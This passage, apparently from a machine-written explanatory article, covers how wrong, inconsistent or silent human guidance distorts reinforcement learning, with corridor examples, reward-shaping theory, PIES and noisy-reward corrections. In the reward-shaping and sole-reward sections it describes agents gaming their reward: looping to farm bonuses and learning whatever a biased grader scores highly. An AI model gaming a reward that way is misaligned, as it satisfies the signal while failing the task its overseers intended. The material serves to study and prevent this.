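# How Wrong or Inconsistent Human Guidance Affects Learning Agents

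## How people guide learning agents and how they get it wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person also guides the agent, usually to speed up learning, since an agent can need an impractical number of attempts to discover what a person sees at a glance. Some tasks also have no ready-made measure of success, so a person has to provide one. But people misjudge, get tired, give feedback too late and disagree with each other. The effect of a mistake depends partly on the mistake and partly on the agent's learning algorithm.

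### An agent in a corridor

In a simple example, an agent stands in a corridor of ten squares, numbered from the left, with an exit just beyond square 1. It can step left or right. The square it stands on is its *state*, and the step it takes is its *action*. Leaving through the exit gives a *reward* of 1 and ends the attempt, while every other step gives 0. This is the *environment reward*, which comes from the task and doesn't depend on what any onlooker thinks. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

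Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so earlier rewards count for more. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as well as possible. With γ = 0.9, stepping left from square 3 has a Q-value of 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward comes two steps later. Stepping right delays the reward by two more steps, so its Q-value is 0.9⁴, about 0.66.

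The agent starts without these numbers and has to estimate them. Q-learning, one of the standard methods in the survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. The first time the agent leaves through the exit, its estimate for stepping left from square 1 rises to 0.5. The next time it steps from square 2 to square 1, the estimate for that step rises to 0.225, although the step brought no reward. Value spreads backwards from the exit, square by square, and a reward that somebody added by mistake spreads in the same way.

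An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate could settle early on a poor habit. To avoid this, it needs *exploration*, or trying actions that do not look best yet. Often, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. It also needs exploration to discover human mistakes, because it cannot find out that someone was wrong about an action it never tries.

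### Four channels

A person can guide the agent through four channels, which differ in what the person supplies. Suppose someone standing by the corridor wants to convey that the agent should go left at square 3.

| Channel | What the person supplies | "Go left here" on square 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A score for something the agent has done | +1 after a step left, −1 after a step right |
| Advice | A recommended action, or a rule for many states | "Step left now", or "if the exit is on your left, step left" |
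| Demonstration | An example of the behaviour | A recording in which the person steers the agent from square 3 to square 2 |
| Constraint | A prohibition | "Never step right from square 3" |

Najar and Chetouani use the word "advice" more widely, for anything a teacher communicates without executing the task, including scores. Scores are worth keeping apart from recommendations because a score can only follow an action the agent has already tried, while a recommendation can come first. A recommendation can also carry more information. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that a yes-or-no score carries one bit, while a recommendation among eight possible actions carries three. In a corridor where the agent can only go left or right, the difference in information disappears, because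 rejecting "right" amounts to recommending "left".

Real systems combine different channels of guidance. In the robot-training method from *GAINS* (2026), an operator can take control from the robot mid-task. The takeover stops the robot's current action, as a prohibition would, and the operator's next actions are a demonstration.

### Slips, convictions and disagreements

The pattern of a person's errors matters a great deal, and how often they occur matters less than one might expect. A *random error* occurs by chance, independently each time, while a *systematic error* is one that the person repeats in the same situations. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates two qualities of feedback. Precise feedback stays the same when the person judges the same thing again, and unbiased feedback has little systematic error.

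A calculation with a weighted coin shows why the difference matters. A careless trainer knows where the exit is, but on each occasion says "left" with probability 0.7 and "right" with probability 0.3. A misinformed trainer says "left" every time on seven of the ten squares and "right" every time on the other three, perhaps because a pillar hides the exit from there. Both are correct 70% of the time. The learner collects n recommendations for each square, n being odd, and goes with the majority. For the careless trainer, the majority on a given square is correct with probability

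P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k recommendations out of n. This comes to 0.70 for one recommendation, 0.84 for five and 0.98 for twenty-five. The expected number of squares on which the learner is wrong falls from 3 to 1.6 and then to about 0.2. With the misinformed trainer it is 3 after one recommendation per square and still 3 after a thousand. All that the extra labels add is unanimity, which a learner can easily mistake for reliability.

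The benefit of averaging depends on errors being independent, and human errors often are not. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, used an algorithm with a single number for the trainer's accuracy, the consistency parameter, and treated each judgement as independent. They conceded in a footnote that a teacher who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Averaging also requires the learner to pool the judgements. In the simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), more frequent advice from a trainer with a consistency of 0.75 slightly lowered the learner's reward.

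Slow reactions can produce errors that look systematic when people recommend actions and close to random when they score them. Bignold and colleagues asked twenty students with no background in machine learning to train an agent on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain speed. Ten students scored the agent's last action and ten recommended the next one, left or right, with half a second to respond at each step. The recommendations were almost twice as accurate as the scores. According to the study, the likely cause is that late key presses were applied to the state after the one the student meant. A late "left" is usually still good advice one step on, but a late score applies to whatever the untrained agent happened to do next. The recommendation errors clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while the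 scoring errors had no obvious pattern. This clustering is what late responses would produce, but the sample is small and the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Raters' tastes also cause systematic errors, which hiring more raters with the same tastes would not correct. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's answers and the training turns their judgements into a reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common faults in such data, including raters' tendency to see longer answers as more helpful and to prefer answers that are fluent but wrong.

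*Inconsistency*, guidance that differs for the same situation, has several causes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the learned reward. If two trainers disagree about square 3 and one of them supplies 60% of the labels, that trainer's view wins a majority vote. A single person's guidance can also vary. *GAINS* attributes inconsistent takeovers partly to fatigue and partly to how often the robot makes decisions. Some variation is deliberate. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes trainers who praise a good action less and less as the agent adopts it. To a learner that treats each score as a fixed property of the action, this looks as if the trainer has changed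 their mind about the action.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistency does not scatter evenly around a stable opinion, so it may not average out. They compared ratings that the same annotator had given to similar prompts on a 100-point scale, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In one dataset 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in another 36% were. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates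 nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a vote that counts all annotators equally leans permissive.

### When the trainer does nothing

Trainers often give no response. When Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge a Pac-Man player's moves on video, the volunteers gave no response 30% of the time on average. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that, in an experiment with scores from key presses and facial expressions, the amount of feedback rose early in training and then dropped sharply.

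What silence means depends on the trainer's habits. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted 227 online training sessions. In 125 of them the trainer mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored incorrect ones, much as dog trainers do with treats. In 93 the trainer responded to both, in 6 mainly punished mistakes, and in 3 rarely responded to anything. Their model has a probability ε that the trainer misjudges an action. It adds a probability μ⁺ of silence after an action that the trainer considers correct, and μ⁻ after one that the trainer considers incorrect. Then

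P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
P(silence | incorrect action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

For a trainer who gives rewards, with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, the probability of silence is 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one, about six times as high. For a trainer who only punishes, the two probabilities are swapped. A learner that interprets silence as approval would therefore be wrong in more than half of the sessions, even though the trainers had made no mistake.

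Instructions also change what a teacher's silence means. On one of the two Pac-Man boards Cederborg and colleagues used, the learner's average score was 413 with critique collected under open instructions and 371 with critique from volunteers told that silence would count as approval. A learner with no teacher averaged 354.

Researchers often test their algorithms on simulated trainers that have few of these faults. Huang, Aronson and Short observe in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* that earlier work often used perfect trainers, which give dense feedback without errors or delay. Newer tests use less perfect trainers, such as the simulated teachers in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which make accidental mistakes 10% or 20% of the time, judge short-sightedly and skip some cases. But they skip cases at random, so their silence carries no meaning,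 and averaging removes accidental mistakes. Robustness in such a test is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can handle a trainer who is confidently wrong.

### Two questions for every channel

Najar and Chetouani distinguish four places where an error in human guidance can enter the algorithm: the reward function, the value estimates, the policy and the single decision. Suppose a person wrongly scores a step left from square 3 with −1. If the algorithm adds the score to the environment reward, Q-learning spreads the error to neighbouring squares. If the algorithm uses the score to correct one Q-value, or the policy on square 3, the damage stays closer to that square. If the guidance only influences the current decision, it changes nothing the agent has stored, and the agent learns from what happens next.

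The independent evidence that could contradict a person's guidance is most often the environment reward, which the agent receives as it acts. This reward requires no effort from the person and does not depend on their opinion. If somebody keeps recommending "right" on square 3, an agent that also tries "left" will find that going left reaches the exit two steps sooner.

This check works only if the agent tries the action. Bignold and colleagues warn that if poor advice discourages an action before the agent has tried it, and the agent never does, it may never find the best policy. A mistaken prohibition creates this situation because it is meant to keep the agent from trying the action. The environment reward can also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) reviews work on agents whose reward is a noisy substitute from imperfect annotators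 or automatic checkers. Correcting for the noise is possible, but one of the methods the paper describes needs an estimate of how often each reward value is mistaken for another.

Some learners have no environment reward. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define standard imitation learning as learning only from recorded states and the demonstrator's actions. Metz and colleagues note that bias is difficult to measure when people's judgements are the only source of reward. Asking the same person again reveals random slips but not a consistent misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so passes every consistency check. The result is an *absorbed error*, a human mistake that becomes part of the learned behaviour without any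 sign that something is wrong. Metz and colleagues suggest comparing the person's feedback with a reference set of cases that already have trusted labels, but this requires someone who can supply those labels.

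## Bonus rewards added by a person

*Reward shaping*, the most direct way to use a person's judgement, adds the person's bonuses to the environment reward, and the agent learns from the sum. The name comes from animal training, where the psychologist B. F. Skinner taught rats to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it. Bonuses can greatly speed up learning when the environment reward is rare, but they can also teach the agent the wrong task, even if the person judges every step correctly.

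### Paid to walk back and forth

Suppose the exit of the corridor pays 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and a trainer adds +1 for every step towards the exit and nothing for a step away from it. An agent that walks straight out from square 3 collects three bonuses and the exit reward, worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × 11 ≈ 12.8. But it can also step left, step back to the right, step left again and never stop. It then collects a bonus on every second step:

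1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The best policy for the summed reward is to stay in the corridor forever. Even on square 1, leaving is worth 11 and turning back is worth nearly 50. The exit reward would have to be about 49 before leaving became better. With a lower discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth only about 5, so the agent leaves.

The trainer was right about which steps were good but didn't penalize steps back, so the agent could earn the same bonus repeatedly. Many people reward good steps without penalizing bad ones, including the trainers in more than half of the sessions that Loftin and colleagues sorted. If the trainer in the corridor also subtracted 1 for every step back, the loop would be worth 1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − … ≈ 0.5, and the agent would leave it.

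In the best-known case, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop, because part of every lap earned the reward. About twenty years later, newer algorithms learned to balance and steer to the goal without any bonus rewards.

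In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the failure in a 20-by-20 grid, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. They added +1 for every step right or down, which is sensible advice for this grid. With a discount factor of 0.99, a right-left loop is again worth about 50 in bonuses. The agent discovered such a loop and got worse at reaching the goal over the course of 100 attempts.

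An agent in a loop never receives the reward for reaching the goal, which is evidence that something is wrong. But the agent learns from the sum of the environment reward and the person's bonus, and that sum is going up. A person who plotted the environment reward on its own would see the problem at once.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The remedy is to attach the person's judgement to places instead of movements. The person gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher the more promising the state looks. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

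F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so that a move to a better state pays and a move to a worse one costs. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the path goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the factor γᵀ shrinks the first term to zero. The first term is also zero if the path ends at an exit whose potential is 0. In both cases the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

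Suppose the potential of each square in the corridor is the negative of its distance to the exit, so square n has potential −n and the exit has 0. A step from square 3 to square 2 then earns 3 − 0.99 × 2 = 1.02, and the step back earns 2 − 0.99 × 3 = −0.97. An agent that goes back and forth between them forever collects bonuses with a discounted total of exactly 3. An agent that walks straight out collects the same total, plus the exit reward. Each round of the loop still gives a small net bonus, but looping no longer earns more than leaving.

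Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that bonuses of this form never change which policies are optimal. The optimal Q-values with and without the bonus are related by

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The bonus shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so their order stays the same. On square 3, it raises the Q-values for left and right from 9.80 and 9.61 to 12.80 and 12.61. Ng and colleagues also proved that if a person knows nothing about how the task works, no other kind of bonus for moves between states is certain to be safe, apart from rescaling the environment reward. They traced several known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not have the potential form.

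The guarantee depends on the potential given to final states. Suppose the corridor has a second exit beyond square 10 that pays nothing, and a mistaken trainer gives it a potential of 20. This exit is eight steps from square 3, so taking it from that square adds 0.99⁸ × 20 ≈ 18.5 to the agent's total. Taking the real exit adds only 9.8, so the agent learns to take the wrong one. Setting the potential of every final state to 0 prevents this, whatever the trainer believes.

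### What a bad potential costs

The theorem establishes which policy is best but not how long an agent needs to find it. Wiewiora's 2003 paper, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares how two agents learn. One receives potential-based bonuses and starts with all its estimates at 0. The other receives no bonuses and starts with the estimate Φ(s) for every action in state s. The paper shows that both agents make the same updates, and that they also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates, as in the ε-greedy rule from the first section. The potential therefore acts as the person's first guess at how valuable each state is. A good guess speeds up learning, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

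An agent can take a long time to unlearn misleading bonuses. Suppose the trainer thinks the exit is at the right end of the corridor, where there is actually a wall, and gives square n the potential 10n. By Wiewiora's result, this is like starting an agent without bonuses but with an initial estimate of 100 for square 10, whose true value is about 9. The agent goes right and keeps bumping into the wall. With a learning rate of 0.5, each bump replaces the estimate for bumping with the average of the old estimate and 0.99 times the best estimate on the same square. This lowers the estimate by at most half a percent, so it takes at least 480 bumps to fall from 100 to 9. An agent with no guidance, stepping left or right at random from square 10, reaches the exit after 110 steps on average.

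A trainer's systematic error in bonus rewards affects the agent only temporarily, but it can slow learning more than the guidance was meant to speed it up. The error fades because the agent keeps getting evidence against it from the environment. It fades slowly in patient agents because they discount future rewards so little at each step.

Wiewiora's proof covers agents that store their estimates in a table. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey from August 2026, explains that adding the same constant to every potential does not change the best policy in theory, but measurably changed how well shaping worked in experiments with neural networks. The survey also cites research from 2023 that identified settings in which potential-based bonuses substantially impaired performance.

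A person may revise the potential during training without losing the guarantee, as Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012. The bonus has to combine the potential of the new state at the moment of arrival with the potential that the old state had at the moment of departure:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

This rule is easy to break by accident. A trainer who wants to phase out the bonuses might multiply each one by a shrinking weight w, giving wₜ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)], but then the terms in the middle of the path no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma notes that the weight has to be applied to the potential itself, giving γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s).

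### The dispute over arbitrary advice

Potentials are an awkward way for people to express what they know, because someone who wants the agent to go left is judging an action, not the value of a square. Researchers had extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, with the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. But Harutyunyan and colleagues pointed out that this form can cancel the advice. If a trainer gives "left" a potential of 1 on both square 3 and square 2, an agent that steps left twice earns a bonus of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 for the first step, which no longer encourages it to go left.

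In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way around this, called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). The trainer names any bonus A(s, a) for any action, and the algorithm works out a matching potential. It does so by learning a second table, Φ, alongside the Q-values:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

Here β is a learning rate. The update resembles the one for Q-values, with the negative of the advice in place of the reward. Once Φ has converged, the term in brackets averages zero, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) on average. The agent therefore receives roughly the bonus the trainer asked for, as a difference between potentials.

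The early results were good. On the 20-by-20 grid, the same advice that had trapped an agent in a loop made the DPBA agent learn much faster than an agent without advice. DPBA also did best on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole leans. Adding this bonus directly did less harm than on the grid, because the aim of cart-pole is to keep going for as long as possible, and a loop can achieve that. But an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have earned no bonus, so adding the bonus directly still changed which policy earned the most total reward.

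Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that DPBA never changes the optimal policy. When potentials depend on actions, the Q-values shift by −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ back to compare actions fairly. They argued that the agent should add back the initial Φ, which they had set to 0, so no correction was needed.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in this argument. A Q-value includes only rewards from the moment the agent takes the action, so the telescoping sum also begins there and leaves the potential at that moment, Φₜ(s, a). The initial value is correct only for the first action of training. There is also a simpler reason to doubt the claim. If the settled bonus equals the raw advice on average, an agent that compares its Q-values without correction is in the same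 position as one that received the raw advice as reward.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this with deliberately bad advice, which the 2015 experiments had not done. They placed an agent in a 2-by-2 grid with a goal worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.3, and gave it a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. When this advice is added directly to the reward, moving away from the goal and back forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10, slightly more than reaching the goal. The DPBA agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration at the start, so too little early exploration did not explain the failure. An agent that added back the current Φ found the best route.

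But when the advice was good and rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the bonus and the correction using values of Φ from different times. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative. Suppose the Q-value of an advised action includes a bonus from when Φ was −0.5, and Φ has since fallen to −0.8. The bonus raised the Q-value by 0.5 and the correction lowers it by 0.8, so the advised action looks worse than it would have without any advice. DPBA also lacks the head start that Wiewiora described, because its potential begins at 0 everywhere.

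### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the environment reward only. It learns a separate table Ψ from the advice only, where Ψ(s, a) estimates how much discounted advice bonus follows from an action. The two meet when the agent chooses what to do. It takes the action with the highest value of

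Q(s, a) + ξ Ψ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every attempt until it reaches 0. From then on, the advice has no influence, and the agent behaves as an ordinary learner with unusual early experience. Under the usual conditions for such learners, it learns the optimal policy even if the advice was terrible.

The constant C determines how long bad advice affects the agent. Suppose the agent's Q-values on square 3 are already accurate, 9.80 for left and 9.61 for right, but a mistaken trainer has made Ψ higher by 1 for right than for left. The agent goes the wrong way as long as ξ exceeds the gap between the Q-values, about 0.195. It first goes left on attempt 42 with C = 50 and on attempt 6 with C = 5.

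In the 2-by-2 grid, the PIES agent found the best route despite the bad advice. Good advice helped it learn only slightly faster than an agent without advice, because the task was so easy. The benefit was clearer on the 20-by-20 grid and on cart-pole, where PIES with good advice learned faster than both the agent without advice and the corrected DPBA.

These tests have two weaknesses. They used misleading advice only in the 2-by-2 grid, so they show little about recovery in a larger task, where bad advice can keep an agent away from the goal for much longer. The researchers also tuned C to the advice, trying several values and reporting the best, which was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good. Someone who doesn't know whether a trainer is reliable cannot choose C this way.

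### Letting results decide

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaced the fixed schedule with a choice the agent makes based on the results of its earlier attempts. Before each attempt, the agent chooses whether to follow the advice or its own Q-values, and afterwards it records how much environment reward it earned. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses between machines ("arms") with unknown payouts and tries to earn as much as possible.

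Choosing between a person's advice and the agent's own policy is difficult because decent advice helps from the start, while the policy starts out poor and improves only with practice. Satsangi and Behboudian illustrated this with two slot-machine arms. One gives an average reward of 0.5 throughout, and the other's reward starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 each time the player chooses it, to a ceiling as high as 0.95. An ε-greedy player, which mostly picks the arm with the best record so far, stuck with the constant arm and never learned how good the other could become.

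They proposed three rules that deal with this to different degrees:

- *Lazy PIES* picks between the two at random. It drops the advice for good once the average result with advice falls below the average without it.
- *Racing PIES* also picks at random, but it uses a neural network to forecast future results. It drops the advice only when an optimistic forecast for the advice is worse than a cautious estimate for the agent's own policy.
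- *UCB-PIES* always follows whichever option has the more optimistic forecast.

The forecasts assume that performance never declines with practice. Lazy and Racing PIES never drop the agent's own policy, so a bad trainer cannot block learning permanently.

Satsangi and Behboudian tested the rules on a 20-by-20 grid with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for every step. Good advice, which rewarded steps towards the goal, sped up learning under all three rules. When the advice rewarded steps away from the goal, Lazy PIES stopped using it almost immediately. The bad advice misled learning under the other two rules for a while, but both recovered.

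The hardest case was well-meant advice with a systematic error, which led the agent east to a corner that gave a reward of only 5 and ended the attempt. An agent that made an ε-greedy choice between the advice and its own policy kept following the advice, since 5 was much better than anything it could achieve alone while untrained. UCB-PIES found the real goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and Racing PIES took longer. Plainly wrong advice was thus easier to detect than advice that was half right. For cart-pole and the video game Pong, the advice came from trained networks, and following it helped as well.

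The bandit approach needs no prior knowledge of the trainer, but its forecasts assume that the results of one option do not depend on how often the agent has chosen the other. This is doubtful because following good advice is meant to improve the agent's own policy through experience.

The approach also judges the advice as a whole. An agent that follows the misinformed trainer from the first section for a complete attempt may never get past the three squares where that trainer is wrong, so it would reject the good advice along with the bad. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest that future work make the choice at every step. A method that Hu and colleagues published in 2020 goes further. According to Bahrpeyma's survey, it learns a weighting function for the bonus by estimating how a change in the weights would affect the environment reward. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the agent could use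 helpful bonuses, ignore harmful ones and turn some unhelpful ones into useful guidance. The drawback is a second layer of optimisation on top of the ordinary learning.

### Which guarantees survive in 2026

Bahrpeyma classifies methods by the strongest guarantee that has withstood later scrutiny, whatever the original papers claimed. DPBA drops from the highest of five classes to the lowest, which contains methods supported only by experiments. PIES is in the second class because it recovers the optimal policy only once the advice no longer has influence. Bahrpeyma does not count PIES as reward shaping, since it never changes the reward.

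The survey lists 21 entries for methods that add a bonus and revise it during training. Six preserve the optimal policy exactly. Five others adjust the bonus according to measured performance, so they can detect when it does harm, but they have no formal guarantee. No method in the survey both preserves the optimal policy exactly and adjusts the bonus according to measured performance. Bahrpeyma presents this as an observation about a hand-picked set of papers and sees no theoretical reason why a method could not do both.

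One promising approach is to have a flexible source of knowledge supply the potential instead of the reward. In a 2026 preprint, Müller and Kudenko used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to compare recordings of an agent's behaviour, then learned a potential from the model's preferences. They update the potential periodically and recalculate the bonuses for experiences that the agent has stored for reuse. They say the 2012 result for changing potentials covers this, but Bahrpeyma could not confirm it. If the update changes only the potential of the state the agent arrived in, the terms no longer cancel. If it changes both potentials, each version of the bonus is safe on its own, but the agent is solving a series of slightly different problems, which the 2012 theorem does not describe.

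None of the 21 entries adds live human feedback to an environment reward. In the survey, the methods built for live feedback either use it to guide the agent's policy or replace the environment reward with it.

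## When human judgement is the only reward

When a person's scores replace the environment reward, the agent has nothing to check them against. It learns whatever earns high scores, including bad work if the person rates it highly. An agent that receives the person's scores as bonuses on top of an environment reward can eventually discover that the bonuses were misleading.

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, studied an agent in this position. It finishes a whole attempt τ and then receives a single score from 0 to K − 1. They define the true reward of an attempt as the average score the person would give it:

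R(τ) = Σ i · P(score = i | τ), summed over i from 0 to K − 1

Under some assumptions about how scores depend on the attempt, they prove that the agent's total shortfall, compared with the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts. The average shortfall per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero, even though individual scores vary. But the best policy here is the one that the person scores highest on average. If someone gives bad attempts a 4 on average and good ones a 3, the agent learns to make bad attempts, and its shortfall still shrinks towards zero.

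### Fewer mistakes, worse result

Suppose an agent can do a task in two ways, and a grader passes or fails each attempt. Method A succeeds 70% of the time and method B 60%. The agent receives only the verdicts, so it comes to prefer the method with the higher pass rate.

A careless grader reverses 20% of the verdicts at random. Method A now passes with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and method B with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. A still looks better, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6. The number of attempts needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the agent needs (10/6)² ≈ 2.8 times as many. The verdicts also become slightly more variable, which raises the factor to about 3. To separate the two methods by two standard errors, the agent has to try each about 540 times instead of 180.

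Another grader judges A's attempts perfectly but passes 30% of B's failures, perhaps because they look finished. B now passes with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, which ranks it above A. If the agent tries both methods equally often, only 6% of this grader's verdicts are wrong, less than a third of the careless grader's error rate. Yet more attempts make the agent more confident that B is better.

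| Grader | Wrong verdicts | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0% | 70% | 60% |
| Reverses 20% of verdicts at random | 20% | 62% | 56% |
| Passes 30% of all failures | 10.5% | 79% | 72% |
| Passes 30% of B's failures only | 6% | 70% | 72% |

A stays ahead if the grader is equally lenient towards both methods. The harm comes from errors that favour one behaviour over another. In this example, B overtakes A once the grader passes more than 25% of B's failures.

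In a task with many steps, even errors that are equally likely at every step can mislead the agent. In the corridor example, suppose a person means to give 1 for leaving and 0 for every other step. If 20% of the scores are reversed, an ordinary step earns 0.2 on average and leaving earns 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying inside forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20, so the agent never leaves. The errors add a constant average reward to each ordinary step, which the agent keeps collecting for as long as it prolongs the attempt.

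### Undoing known error rates

An agent that knows the error rates can remove this distortion, as Wang, Liu and Li (2018) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. Let e₊ be the probability that a true 1 arrives as a 0, and e₋ the probability that a true 0 arrives as a 1. The agent replaces each score with a corrected one:

received 1 → (1 − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)
received 0 → −e₋ / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

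If both rates are 20%, the correction turns a 1 into 1.33 and a 0 into −0.33. A true 1 then yields 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and a true 0 yields 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. In the corridor, wandering once again earns an average reward of 0, so the agent leaves. For more than two score levels, Wang and colleagues put the probability of each possible confusion in a matrix C and multiply the list of reward values by the inverse of C. They proved that Q-learning with the corrected scores still converges to the optimal Q-values.

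The correction removes the bias but cannot restore lost information. The corrected scores vary more than the true ones, and the number of samples that guarantees a good policy grows by a factor of up to 1/det(C)². With two score levels, det(C) is 1 − e₊ − e₋, so this limit is 2.8 if 20% of the scores at each level are reversed and 25 if 40% are. At 50% it becomes infinite because the scores are random.

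The method generally worked well in the experiments. On cart-pole, where the best possible score is 200, a Q-learning agent at the highest noise level in the comparison averaged 57 without correction, 178 with corrected scores, and 172 when it also had to estimate the error rates. Across five Atari games, correction with estimated rates raised scores by an average of 85% at a noise level of 0.1 and 81% at 0.3. But the gains were uneven, and in Seaquest correction lowered the score at the 0.3 level from 409 to 262.

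To estimate the error rates, the agent collects repeated scores for the same action in the same state, treats the majority as the truth and counts the deviations. This works only if the true reward for that action is always the same. Method A's pass rate of 62% could mean that it succeeds 70% of the time and the grader is careless, or that it succeeds 62% of the time and the grader is perfect. Collecting more verdicts cannot distinguish between these two cases.

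The estimate can't detect a systematic error. If a trainer mistakenly scores "left" on square 3 as wrong every time, the scores all agree, so the agent concludes that they contain no errors. The correction also assumes the same error rates everywhere, which isn't true of the grader who favours B. A single correction rescales both pass rates in the same way and leaves B ahead.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. The extended model can describe distortions that change which policy is best, but the distortion still depends only on the size of the true reward, not on what the agent did to earn it.

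### Different worlds, identical scores

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked how well an agent can do if it knows nothing about how its reward might be wrong. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The corruption can differ from state to state, so the model covers biased graders as well as broken sensors. An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true rewards.

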